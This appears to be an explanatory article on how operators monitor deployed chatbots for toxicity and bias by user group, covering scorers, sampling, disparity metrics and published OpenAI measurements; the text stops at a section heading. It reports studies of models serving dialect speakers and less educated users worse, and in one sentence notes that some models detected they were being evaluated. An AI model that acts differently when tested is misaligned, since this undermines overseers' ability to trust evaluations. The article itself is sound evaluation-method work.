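# Tracking toxicity and bias by user group in a deployed AI model

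## What does it mean to track toxicity and bias by user group?

Companies that run chatbots and other language models have begun to monitor them after release as well as before it, checking for toxicity and bias among other things. The operator samples live conversations, runs software that scores each one for offensive language or unequal treatment, and follows the rates over time. To track by user group, the operator also computes the rates separately for users grouped by some attribute, such as gender, age band, language or dialect. The purpose is to find out whether a system that behaves acceptably overall treats some of its users worse than others.

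In 2019, Google released a toolkit for computing error rates by group. *Fairness Indicators* (Xu and Doshi, 2019) presented it as a first step towards finding unequal effects in classifiers. Practice for generative models is less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few agreed methods for doing it. One workshop participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

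### The basic terms

Toxicity means rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language, and whoever builds the measuring tool decides exactly what counts. For most of the past decade the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and stress that toxicity in this sense is broader than hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. For example, a chatbot that calls a user an idiot has produced toxic text but not hate speech.

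A scorer is the classifier or language model that assigns a toxicity or bias score to a text. Perspective, a scorer that Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026, takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Turning these scores into a rate requires choosing a threshold, say 0.8, and counting the texts above it. Language models have become the main tools for scoring toxicity, according to *When to Invoke* (2026). A language model that scores texts against a written rubric is called an LLM judge.

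A bias metric measures how much a model's refusals, answer quality or stereotyped content differ between groups. A scorer can rate toxicity one text at a time, but bias usually becomes visible only when responses are compared. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that receives the same question from two users and advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Neither reply is rude, and a toxicity scorer would flag neither. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about news in *GPF-LiveNews*. They asked 23 models to explain the same stories to people of 42 stated identities, and they note that a model can politely present one event as a risk to one audience and an opportunity to another.

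A user group is a set of users who share an attribute and for whom the operator computes a metric separately. The aggregate rate is the same metric computed over all users. A disparity is a difference or ratio between the values of one metric in two user groups, whatever its cause, so the word does not imply that anyone is at fault. According to TensorFlow's guide to the Google toolkit, a gap between groups may be a sign of unfairness, but equal numbers on every metric would not prove a model fair.

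### To a group, about a group, from a group

A phrase like "toxicity for Muslim users" can refer to any of three measurements: toxic output sent to members of the group, toxic output about the group, and the group's own messages being flagged or refused. These measurements need different data and reveal different harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) assembles a common vocabulary for the harms from 172 articles and frameworks. Representational harm covers stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group. Quality-of-service harm means a system works worse for some people because of who they are. Allocative harm means a system withholds opportunities or resources from them.

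To measure toxic output sent to a group's members, the operator sorts conversations by who the user is and scores the model's replies. This can reveal insults and condescension toward those users. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text by native speakers of ten varieties of English and had native speakers judge the replies. The judges rated demeaning content 25% worse, stereotyping 19% worse and condescension 15% worse in replies to the other eight varieties than in replies to standard American and British English. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the study is still a clear example of this kind of measurement.

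The judges also found that the models understood the eight varieties less well, which is a quality-of-service harm that can occur without any toxic language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) attached short user biographies to factual questions. The three models they tested answered less accurately when the biography described someone who was less educated or not a native English speaker, and accuracy fell furthest when it described someone who was both. An operator who tracked only toxicity would have missed this. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) notes that such gaps force some people to put in extra effort to get what others get at once.

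Toxic output about a group is different from toxic output shown to that group, since the person who receives it may not belong to the group. To track it, the operator sorts texts by the people they mention. The main harm is representational, and it reaches whoever reads the text. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models respond to harmful and harmless prompts, found that models often protect prominent racial and religious groups more strongly than disabled people, and it describes the disparities as "invisible to aggregate toxicity metrics." Splitting results by user group would not reveal them either, because if someone without a disability asks for cruel jokes about disabled people and gets them, the toxic text counts towards that user's group.

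When a scorer rates the messages that a group's members write, the harm to look for is silencing. The relevant measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the scorer flags. Xu and Doshi warned in 2019 that a moderation system that keeps marking harmless comments from certain groups as toxic shuts those groups out of the conversation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites surveys in which Black and trans users were more likely to lose posts or accounts for discussing identity or justice, and research in which classifiers mistook reclaimed LGBTQIA+ slurs for hate. In a chatbot, the equivalent is a refusal or a stock safety reply. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) quotes a participant who "felt stonewalled by the responses."

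The three are hard to separate in practice, partly because many scorers react to the mere mention of a group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services flag too much speech related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Muslim and Jewish people and miss much of the hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latinx people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard, a safety filter for language models, flagged mentions of three world regions, including Western Europe, at rates between 6.5% and 11.5%, against a baseline of 26.2%. People probably write about their own communities more than outsiders do, so a filter that is overly sensitive to a group's name will tend to flag messages from that group's members. A rise in flags on one group's conversations could therefore mean that the model has started insulting these users, or that the filter has started wrongly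 flagging their messages. An operator can't tell which without recording whether the flagged text came from the user or the model.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

Developers test for bias before release. OpenAI's system card (the published safety report) for its GPT-5.6 models describes a test of more than 600 prompts. The user gives a name that is more common among men or among women and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale, and GPT-4o rates the differences between the replies for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic and divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the estimate of what users experience depends heavily on the factor of ten, which may not be the same for every kind of user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the error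 rates in its tests on challenging prompts do not represent average production traffic, and the company continues to monitor the same categories after launch.

Real users are more varied than any test set. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Test writers also have to imagine who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared judges' safety ratings of health and financial advice from three leading models of that year, with and without information about the user. Health advice that scored 5 out of 7 without this context scored 4 with it for users of medium vulnerability. Rating advice without context amounts to rating it for an average user, which can overstate how safe it is for the people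 most at risk.

The system also changes. Haque and colleagues note that developers fine-tune the model, alter the documents it retrieves, route requests differently and update the safety layers around it, so a result from one month may not hold in the next. Fixed public test prompts also become less useful as developers tune their systems to them, because a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test.

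Some disparities exist only on certain days. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recomputes differences between groups as new decisions arrive. They ran it on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, using data from a public European Union database. The metric was the share of decisions that the store automated, which does not measure toxicity. For Italian and English content, the share stayed above 90% all month. For German content, it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A single check on a Sunday would have missed the drops for German content.

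### How an average conceals a small group

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, 95% of them with users in group A and 5% with users in group B. For simplicity, the operator scores every conversation. The toxic-response rate here is the share of conversations in which the scorer flags a reply from the model. In the first month, the rate is 0.10% in both groups. In the second month, perhaps after a model update, B's rate rises to 0.60% while A's stays at 0.10%.

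| | Conversations per month | Toxic, first month | Toxic, second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950,000 | 950 (0.10%) | 950 (0.10%) |
| Group B | 50,000 | 50 (0.10%) | 300 (0.60%) |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.10%) | 1,250 (0.125%) |

Members of group B now meet toxic replies six times as often as before. The aggregate rate has moved by a fortieth of a percentage point. The reason is that the aggregate is a weighted average, in which each group's weight is its share of the conversations:

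aggregate rate = (A's share × A's rate) + (B's share × B's rate)

For the second month this gives 0.95 × 0.10% + 0.05 × 0.60% = 0.095% + 0.030% = 0.125%. With any number of groups, if the shares stay fixed, a change in one group's rate changes the aggregate by that amount times the group's share. B's rate rose by 0.50 percentage points and its share is 0.05, so the increase added 0.025 points to the aggregate.

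An operator who watches only the total could easily miss the rise in B's rate. If the alarm is set at an aggregate of 0.15%, it won't go off until B's rate reaches 1.10%, eleven times its starting value. The total also doesn't show which group is affected. If the 250 additional toxic replies had gone to group A instead, the overall rate would still have been 0.125%, and A's rate would have risen only to about 0.126%. And if the update had also slightly lowered A's rate, to about 0.074%, the total would have stayed at 0.10% even as B's rate rose sixfold.

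OpenAI's measurements showed a similar pattern, though split by task instead of by user group. Eloundou and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt under different user names and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs across random English prompts. For requests to write a story, the average rating for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%.

### Three conditions for reading a disparity

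Splitting the results by group lets the operator compare 0.60% with 0.10%. That disparity is evidence about the model only if the score is sound. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic. If a scorer makes more such mistakes on group B's conversations than on group A's, its errors account for some or all of the disparity.

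The group labels also have to be accurate. Many operators don't record the attribute they want to split by, and TensorFlow's guide suggests proxies such as geography, while noting that geography is not equivalent to ethnicity. Wrong labels make the groups look more alike than they are. If the true rate is 0.10% for group A and 0.60% for group B, but half the conversations labelled B came from group A, the measured rate for B would be 0.35%.

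Finally, the operator needs enough data. The example assumed that the operator scored all 1,000,000 conversations. If the operator scored a random 1% of them instead, about 500 would be from group B, and on average 0.5 of those would be toxic in the first month and 3 in the second. A count of one or two would be unremarkable in either month.

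## How are the metrics computed on live traffic?

To get a figure such as 0.60% for group B, the operator in the example would log conversations, remove identifying details, draw a sample, score it, attach group labels and add up the results for each week or month. It would then compare the groups. A large enough disparity would trigger an alert and a human review of conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a detailed public account of the early steps. The researchers measured 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, including harassment and hate, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They did not split the rates by user group, but an operator who wanted to would follow much the same steps.

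### From logged conversations to a rate

The operator can compute metrics only on the conversations in its log. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own employees, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' software. They caution that their rates best describe this filtered traffic. Filtering matters more when the operator compares groups, because if members of one group opt out of data use more often than others, the log contains fewer of them, and those who remain may not be typical.

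OpenAI's software then removed account identifiers and other identifying information. This protects users but makes it harder to split the metrics by group, because the operator can no longer look up a user's age band from the account. The operator has to copy a coarse attribute onto the record before removing the identifiers. De-identification can also distort the scores. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it suspects that de-identification caused false positives in the fabricated-facts category.

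Scoring costs money, so the operator draws a sample. Suppose it can afford to score 20,000 conversations a month. A uniform sample would contain about 1,000 from group B, of which about 6 would be toxic in the second month. The operator can learn more about B by oversampling it, for example by drawing 10,000 conversations from each group. It would then expect about 10 toxic conversations from A and 60 from B. The raw rate in this sample, 70 out of 20,000 or 0.35%, is far too high as an estimate for all users, because B makes up half the sample but only 5% of the traffic. To correct for this, the operator weights each sampled conversation by the number of real ones it stands for:

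weight = conversations in the group ÷ sampled conversations from the group

Each A conversation counts 95 times and each B conversation 5 times. The weighted total is 10 × 95 + 60 × 5 = 1,250 toxic conversations in a million, which gives the correct aggregate rate of 0.125%. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the resulting bias.

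They used GPT-5 Thinking as the LLM judge, with separate instructions for each kind of behaviour. (The next section covers how far to trust scores from an LLM judge.) The judge labelled only the last reply in each sampled exchange, so their rates are per turn, whereas the rates in the running example are per conversation. Two groups with the same rate per turn will have different rates per conversation if one of them tends to have longer conversations. If 0.05% of replies are toxic, a conversation with 4 replies has about a 0.2% chance of containing a toxic one, and a conversation with 20 replies has about a 1% chance.

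The operator needs the group label before sampling if it wants to oversample some groups, but it should hide the label from the judge, which might otherwise score the same reply differently for different users. The operator then combines the scores by group and time window. A monthly figure uses about four times as much data as a weekly one, but a problem that starts early in the month may go unnoticed until the month ends. One figure per model version would be too coarse. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

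When a disparity crosses a threshold, someone has to read the conversations behind it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 out of 1 on a set of difficult prompts about hate, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. Reviewers usually see only part of what a scorer flags. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents grades severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly read the cases graded 3 or 4. If a chatbot monitor used a similar rule, reviewers would rarely see mild condescension, even if one group received it every day.

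### Gap, ratio and worst group

Write r_A and r_B for the rates in the two groups. The four most common summaries give these values in the running example:

| Measure | Formula | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | r_B − r_A | 0 | 0.50 percentage points |
| Ratio | r_B ÷ r_A | 1 | 6 |
| Worst-group rate | highest rate in any group | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Max-min range | highest rate − lowest rate | 0 | 0.50 percentage points |

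With two groups, the range is the gap between their rates. With ten language groups, there are 45 pairwise gaps, and the range reduces them to one number. But if an update raised every group's rate by half a percentage point, the range would not change, while the worst-group rate would rise. An operator who wants to know whether any group is badly served should therefore track the worst-group rate as well.

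One problem can have the larger gap while another has the larger ratio. Suppose the chatbot also refuses harmless requests in 4% of conversations with group A and 6% with group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 0.10% | 0.60% | 0.50 points | 6 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 1.5 |

Toxicity is the larger problem when measured by the ratio, but refusals are the larger problem when measured by the gap. In the 50,000 conversations with group B, the gaps amount to 250 additional toxic replies and 1,000 additional refusals. The gap better indicates how many people a disparity affects, while the ratio is more sensitive to unequal treatment when the events are rare. Neither metric accounts for how much worse an insult is than a refusal.

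The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. If a fix cut the toxic rate from 0.10% to 0.02% for group A and from 0.60% to 0.24% for group B, the gap would shrink from 0.50 to 0.22 points while the ratio doubled from 6 to 12. Both groups would be better off, but someone who saw only the ratio on a dashboard would think things had got worse.

Ratios also stop working when a count is zero. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count and one to each sample size, so K events among N texts give a rate of (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). A sample of 500 conversations with no toxic replies then has a rate of about 0.10% instead of zero.

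All these measures use the scorer's flags. If people have also labelled the conversations, the operator can compare the scorer's mistakes:

false positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts

false negative rate = toxic texts missed ÷ all toxic texts

The gap in either rate is again B's value minus A's. Suppose reviewers had labelled every conversation in the second month and found the following:

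| | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 760 | 190 | 190 | 948,860 |
| Group B | 120 | 30 | 180 | 49,670 |

The false negative rate is 20% in both groups (190 of 950 and 30 of 150), so the gap is zero. The false positive rate is 0.02% for A and 0.36% for B, a gap of 0.34 percentage points and a ratio of 18. The true toxic rates are 0.10% for A and 0.30% for B, so members of group B receive toxic replies three times as often, although the scorer flags their conversations six times as often. Labelling a million conversations by hand is infeasible, so in practice operators estimate these rates from a labelled sample. The sample has to include conversations that the scorer did not flag, because all the misses are among them.

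### What monitoring tools offer

Several commercial platforms compute such measures automatically. In Red Hat's OpenShift AI, according to the documentation page *Monitoring model bias*, the user names a protected attribute, a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group, the outcome to watch and a threshold. The platform then recomputes the gap or the ratio at intervals over the latest batch of outputs (5,000 in the example) and plots the result. In Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models*, the user defines a group with a condition such as "age < 25", and the software compares everyone who meets it with everyone who doesn't. The software reports several differences, including those in outcomes, precision and false positive rates, and can alert a person on call.

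The suggested thresholds can be badly wrong for rare events. Red Hat treats a gap between −0.1 and 0.1 as reasonably fair and gives 0.8 to 1.2 as an example of an acceptable ratio. Both measures use the rate of the favourable outcome, which in the running example is a conversation with no toxic reply. In the second month, that rate is 99.90% for group A and 99.40% for group B. The gap is −0.005 and the ratio is 0.995, so the platform would flag nothing, even though group B's toxic rate has risen sixfold. If the operator entered the toxic reply as the outcome instead, the ratio would be 6, but the gap would still be far inside the limits. Limits like these make more sense for common outcomes such as loan approvals. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) advises against any fixed target for general-purpose systems, such as selection rates within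 80% of each other, because the right target depends on a context that nobody knows in advance.

Both platforms work with outputs that fall into categories, such as whether a borrower will default. To use them for a chatbot, the operator would first have to run a scorer on the replies and feed in its verdicts. LangFair, an open toolkit from the US health company CVS Health, works on text directly. Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness in Large Language Model Use Cases*, explains that the user supplies a model and a sample of prompts from the intended application, and the toolkit generates the responses and scores them. It offers three measures of toxicity:

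- Toxic fraction is the share of all responses that score at least 0.5.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of several responses, usually 25, scores at least 0.5.
- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among those responses, averaged over the prompts.

On live traffic, a prompt normally gets one response, so the toxic fraction is the only one of the three metrics an operator can compute without generating more text. The metrics are not interchangeable. For example, if every response had an independent 0.10% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 responses would be about 2.5%, and if the chance were 0.60%, it would be about 14%.

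### Three ways to compare groups

So far the operator has been doing observational monitoring, which compares the replies that real users in different groups received. It covers whatever users ask, and it can reveal problems that no test writer thought of, provided the scorer recognises them. But it can't show whether the model would have treated two people differently if they had sent the same message. Bouchard cites tests in which toxic prompts were 26 to 101 times as likely as non-toxic ones to draw toxic responses. If the factor were 50, a group in which one prompt in ten was toxic would have about six times the toxic-reply rate of a group that sent no toxic prompts, even if the model's replies didn't depend on who was asking. That is as large as the disparity in the running example.

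To address this problem, the operator can use counterfactual replay, which means sending the same prompt again with only a signal of the user's identity changed, such as the name in the user's profile, and comparing the responses. In the example, the operator could take group B's conversations from the second month and generate the replies twice, once with the original signal and once with a signal typical of group A. It generates new replies with the original signal, instead of reusing the logged ones, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the toxic rate is 0.60% with B's signal and 0.10% with A's, the signal causes the disparity. If the rate is 0.60% with both, something else causes it, perhaps the topics or the way the messages are written.

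Replay can only detect the effect of the signal that the operator changes. Changing a name leaves the user's dialect in place, and rewriting a message in another dialect can easily change its meaning. Replay is also poor at detecting harms that come with a group's typical requests. If a chatbot answers questions about a certain religion rudely no matter who asks, swapping user names will show no difference, even though members of that religion probably ask most of those questions. Bouchard's version changes words inside the prompt, for example "he" to "she", and requires the average difference between the two responses to stay below a chosen tolerance. This mainly tests how the model treats the people mentioned in the prompt. OpenAI's name-based evaluation, which a later section covers, changes the user's name instead.

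The remaining design is a fixed prompt set, which the operator runs on each version of the model. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in users can't affect the result. The set can also include dangerous requests that are too rare to appear in a sample of traffic. To compare groups, the operator must write matching prompts for each one. A set with nothing in group B's dialect would miss a problem that only that dialect triggers. The scorer has to stay the same too. OpenAI reruns older models alongside each new one, and warns in its GPT-6 Astra card against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

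A fixed set of difficult prompts can also be a poor guide to whether a failure is becoming more or less common in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared results on OpenAI's difficult prompts with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of them, about as many as expected by chance. For extremist content, all the models had perfect scores on the prompts, but the measured rate in real traffic rose from 0.1 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1.

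The designs can also give conflicting results when a new model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives GPT-5.1 Instant a score of 0.883 on a fixed set of difficult mental health conversations, down from 0.944 for the previous version. In a live trial that gave some users the new model, undesired responses seemed to become slightly less common. Both results could be correct. OpenAI describes the fixed conversations as close to a worst case, with bad replies from earlier models already in them, while the live trial reflected normal use. But the trial was small and undesired responses were rare, so OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the improvement.

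### Building a custom metric

Toxicity scorers are available off the shelf, but the operator has to build its own scorers for many kinds of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains how the company did this for ChatGPT. OpenAI chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. It then wrote about 500 prompts, five for each topic, with different slants: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the neutral question is about the role the border plays, while the charged conservative one describes immigration as an invasion.

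OpenAI then studied the models' replies and defined five axes of bias:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means stressing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for just one.
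- Political refusal means declining a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI turned the axes into instructions for an LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, which scored each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1. Staff also wrote reference answers, checked the judge against them, and revised the instructions until it handled each axis reliably. The rubric is so strict that even the reference answers did not score exactly zero, so a score is easier to interpret next to another model's score than on its own. Of the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models tested scored about 30% lower. One of those two was also the judge, so an independent judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

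The models stayed close to neutral on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Across model families, replies to charged liberal prompts were less objective than replies to charged conservative ones. The most common problems were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation. The asymmetry may come from the models, but it could also arise if the judge was stricter about one kind of reply, or if the charged liberal prompts were more provocative, since it is hard to write equally inflammatory questions from opposite sides. The disparity is also between kinds of prompt rather than groups of users, so people on the left would receive more biased replies only if they wrote more charged liberal prompts.

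OpenAI also applied the judge to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred dealt with politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. An operator that tracks a bias metric by group should therefore also report the rate among conversations where that bias could occur. Otherwise, a group that rarely discusses politics will seem to be treated more fairly than one that often does.

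### How often does ChatGPT produce harassment?

OpenAI also publishes estimates of how often its models produce disallowed content. For an unreleased model, the company uses a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes real conversations with the current model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses an LLM judge to label the result. This method keeps the user's side of the conversation and changes the model, whereas counterfactual replay changes the user's identity.

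OpenAI used traffic from GPT-5.4 Thinking to estimate that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy. The estimate doesn't account for the filters around the model, so the company expects users to encounter a lower rate. It calls the method experimental and says that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. Traffic and the scoring pipeline change over time, and a simulation can't fully reproduce the conditions of a real conversation. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies, the rates differed from those in the real traffic, which shows that the simulation itself introduces error.

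Williams and colleagues later compared such forecasts with the rates they measured after release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the measured rates. The table gives results per 100,000 turns for the Thinking version of each model.

| | Harassment, forecast | Harassment, measured | Hate, forecast | Hate, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
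| GPT-5 | – | 32.0 | – | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

All three harassment forecasts were little more than half the measured rate. The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. It was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users wrote. That is encouraging because OpenAI can fix its simulation.

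Such estimates can easily mislead when the way they are measured changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts harassment at about 8.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI warns that it has changed the pipeline too much for its earlier estimates to be comparable. When it simulated both models with the new pipeline, the only significant changes in disallowed content were a rise of about 40% in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. A test that can detect 40% changes would be very unlikely to miss a sixfold drop in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement must come from the new way of measuring.

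OpenAI gives these rates by type of content and by model, but not by user group. The closest equivalent is a set of results for users under 18, which first appeared in August 2026. On difficult prompts about eating disorders, for example, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.808 and the model it replaced at 0.635. Like the company's other scores on difficult prompts, these don't measure rates in ordinary use. They also can't be used to compare teenagers with adults, because OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers in several areas.

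The results could be split by group, but measuring equally rare behaviour in a small group would take a much larger sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulations could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A group that sends 5% of the messages would make up only a twentieth of the same sample, so the limit for that group would be about 1 in 10,000.

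## What does a toxicity score measure, and whose language does it misjudge?

Every rate in the running example comes from counting a scorer's verdicts. To build a scorer such as Perspective API, the developer defines toxicity, asks people to rate sample texts, combines their ratings into one label per text, trains a model to predict the labels, and chooses the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Each step can introduce mistakes, which may affect one user group more than another. An LLM judge can follow a written rubric without training on labels, but the operator still needs human ratings to check its verdicts.

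### From a definition to a score

Perspective is the best-documented example, partly because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their scorers. Hartmann and colleagues therefore caution that its many known faults are not evidence that it was worse than its closed competitors.

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but the rating scheme required only one of the two. A rater could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if nobody would leave over it, and the model learned from the raters' labels. It is also doubtful that toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

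Perspective scored each text without information about who was speaking, to whom, or what came before. It therefore could not detect when a chatbot's "Yes, exactly" endorsed a slur in the previous message. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 English words, so an insult after that point would not have affected the score.

Jigsaw normalised the score against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, so it can't be read as the probability that a text is toxic in traffic where toxicity is rarer. Suppose 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 in that collection are toxic. A toxic text is then four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. In traffic where one text in 1,000 is toxic, there would be 4 toxic texts with that score for every 999 harmless ones, so only about 0.4% of the texts scoring 0.8 would be toxic.

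Someone also has to choose the score at which a text counts as toxic. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) counted a chatbot's reply as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more, while other researchers used 0.7. Jigsaw offered guidance on thresholds but had checked them only for particular kinds of text. The choice can create or remove a disparity between groups. If many harmless texts in one dialect score between 0.5 and 0.7, its speakers will seem to have a problem only at the lower threshold, so it helps to compute the rates at several thresholds. Sometimes no threshold works well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, in which the best F1 score was 0.33. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect scorer would get 1.

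Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, then to grade the resulting models. If it wrongly removed harmless text in some dialect, the model learned less about how speakers of that dialect write, and the grade could not reveal the loss because it came from the same scorer. An operator can reduce this risk by monitoring with a scorer that was not used in training the model.

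### Words that name a group

The early errors with sentences like "I am a gay man" came from the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a scorer that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic. The model learned this pattern and applied it to sentences that weren't toxic.

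To measure the problem, the researchers put 51 identity terms into sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some hateful. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the term, so any differences in error rates between terms come from the terms themselves. They then added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, to the training data and retrained the model. Differences in the false positive rate between terms shrank by 29%, while accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

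Those models are outdated, but the same kind of error persisted in commercial products. *Lost in Moderation* tested five moderation services in 2024 and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

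### When one threshold does not suit every group

A scorer can work well within each group and still treat the groups unequally. The standard measures of this inequality use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the toxic text always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

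Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, defined three versions, which differ in where the two texts come from:

| Measure | Toxic text from | Harmless text from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The scorer can't tell toxic from harmless within the group |
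| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | everyone else | the group | The group's harmless texts score too high, which causes false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | everyone else | The group's toxic texts score too low, which causes misses |

The first version of Perspective was tested on template sentences with the word "homosexual". It almost always scored toxic sentences containing the word above harmless ones containing it (subgroup AUC 0.98) and above harmless ones without it (BNSP AUC 1.0). But it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it more than half the time (BPSN AUC 0.43). Any threshold low enough to catch most toxic sentences would therefore have flagged many harmless ones about gay people. In a later version, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.91, but for "gay" it had risen only from 0.57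 to 0.84.

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on 1.8 million real comments and found more bias than with the simple templates. The later version did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had focused its fix, but differed much less from the earlier one when comments of every length were included.

These tests group texts by whom they mention. An operator can calculate the same three measures for texts grouped by the users who write or receive them, but it should not rely on the subgroup AUC alone. If the scorer adds 0.2 to the score of every text in group B's dialect, the ranking of texts within group B doesn't change, so the subgroup AUC doesn't either, but more of B's harmless texts cross the common threshold.

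### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

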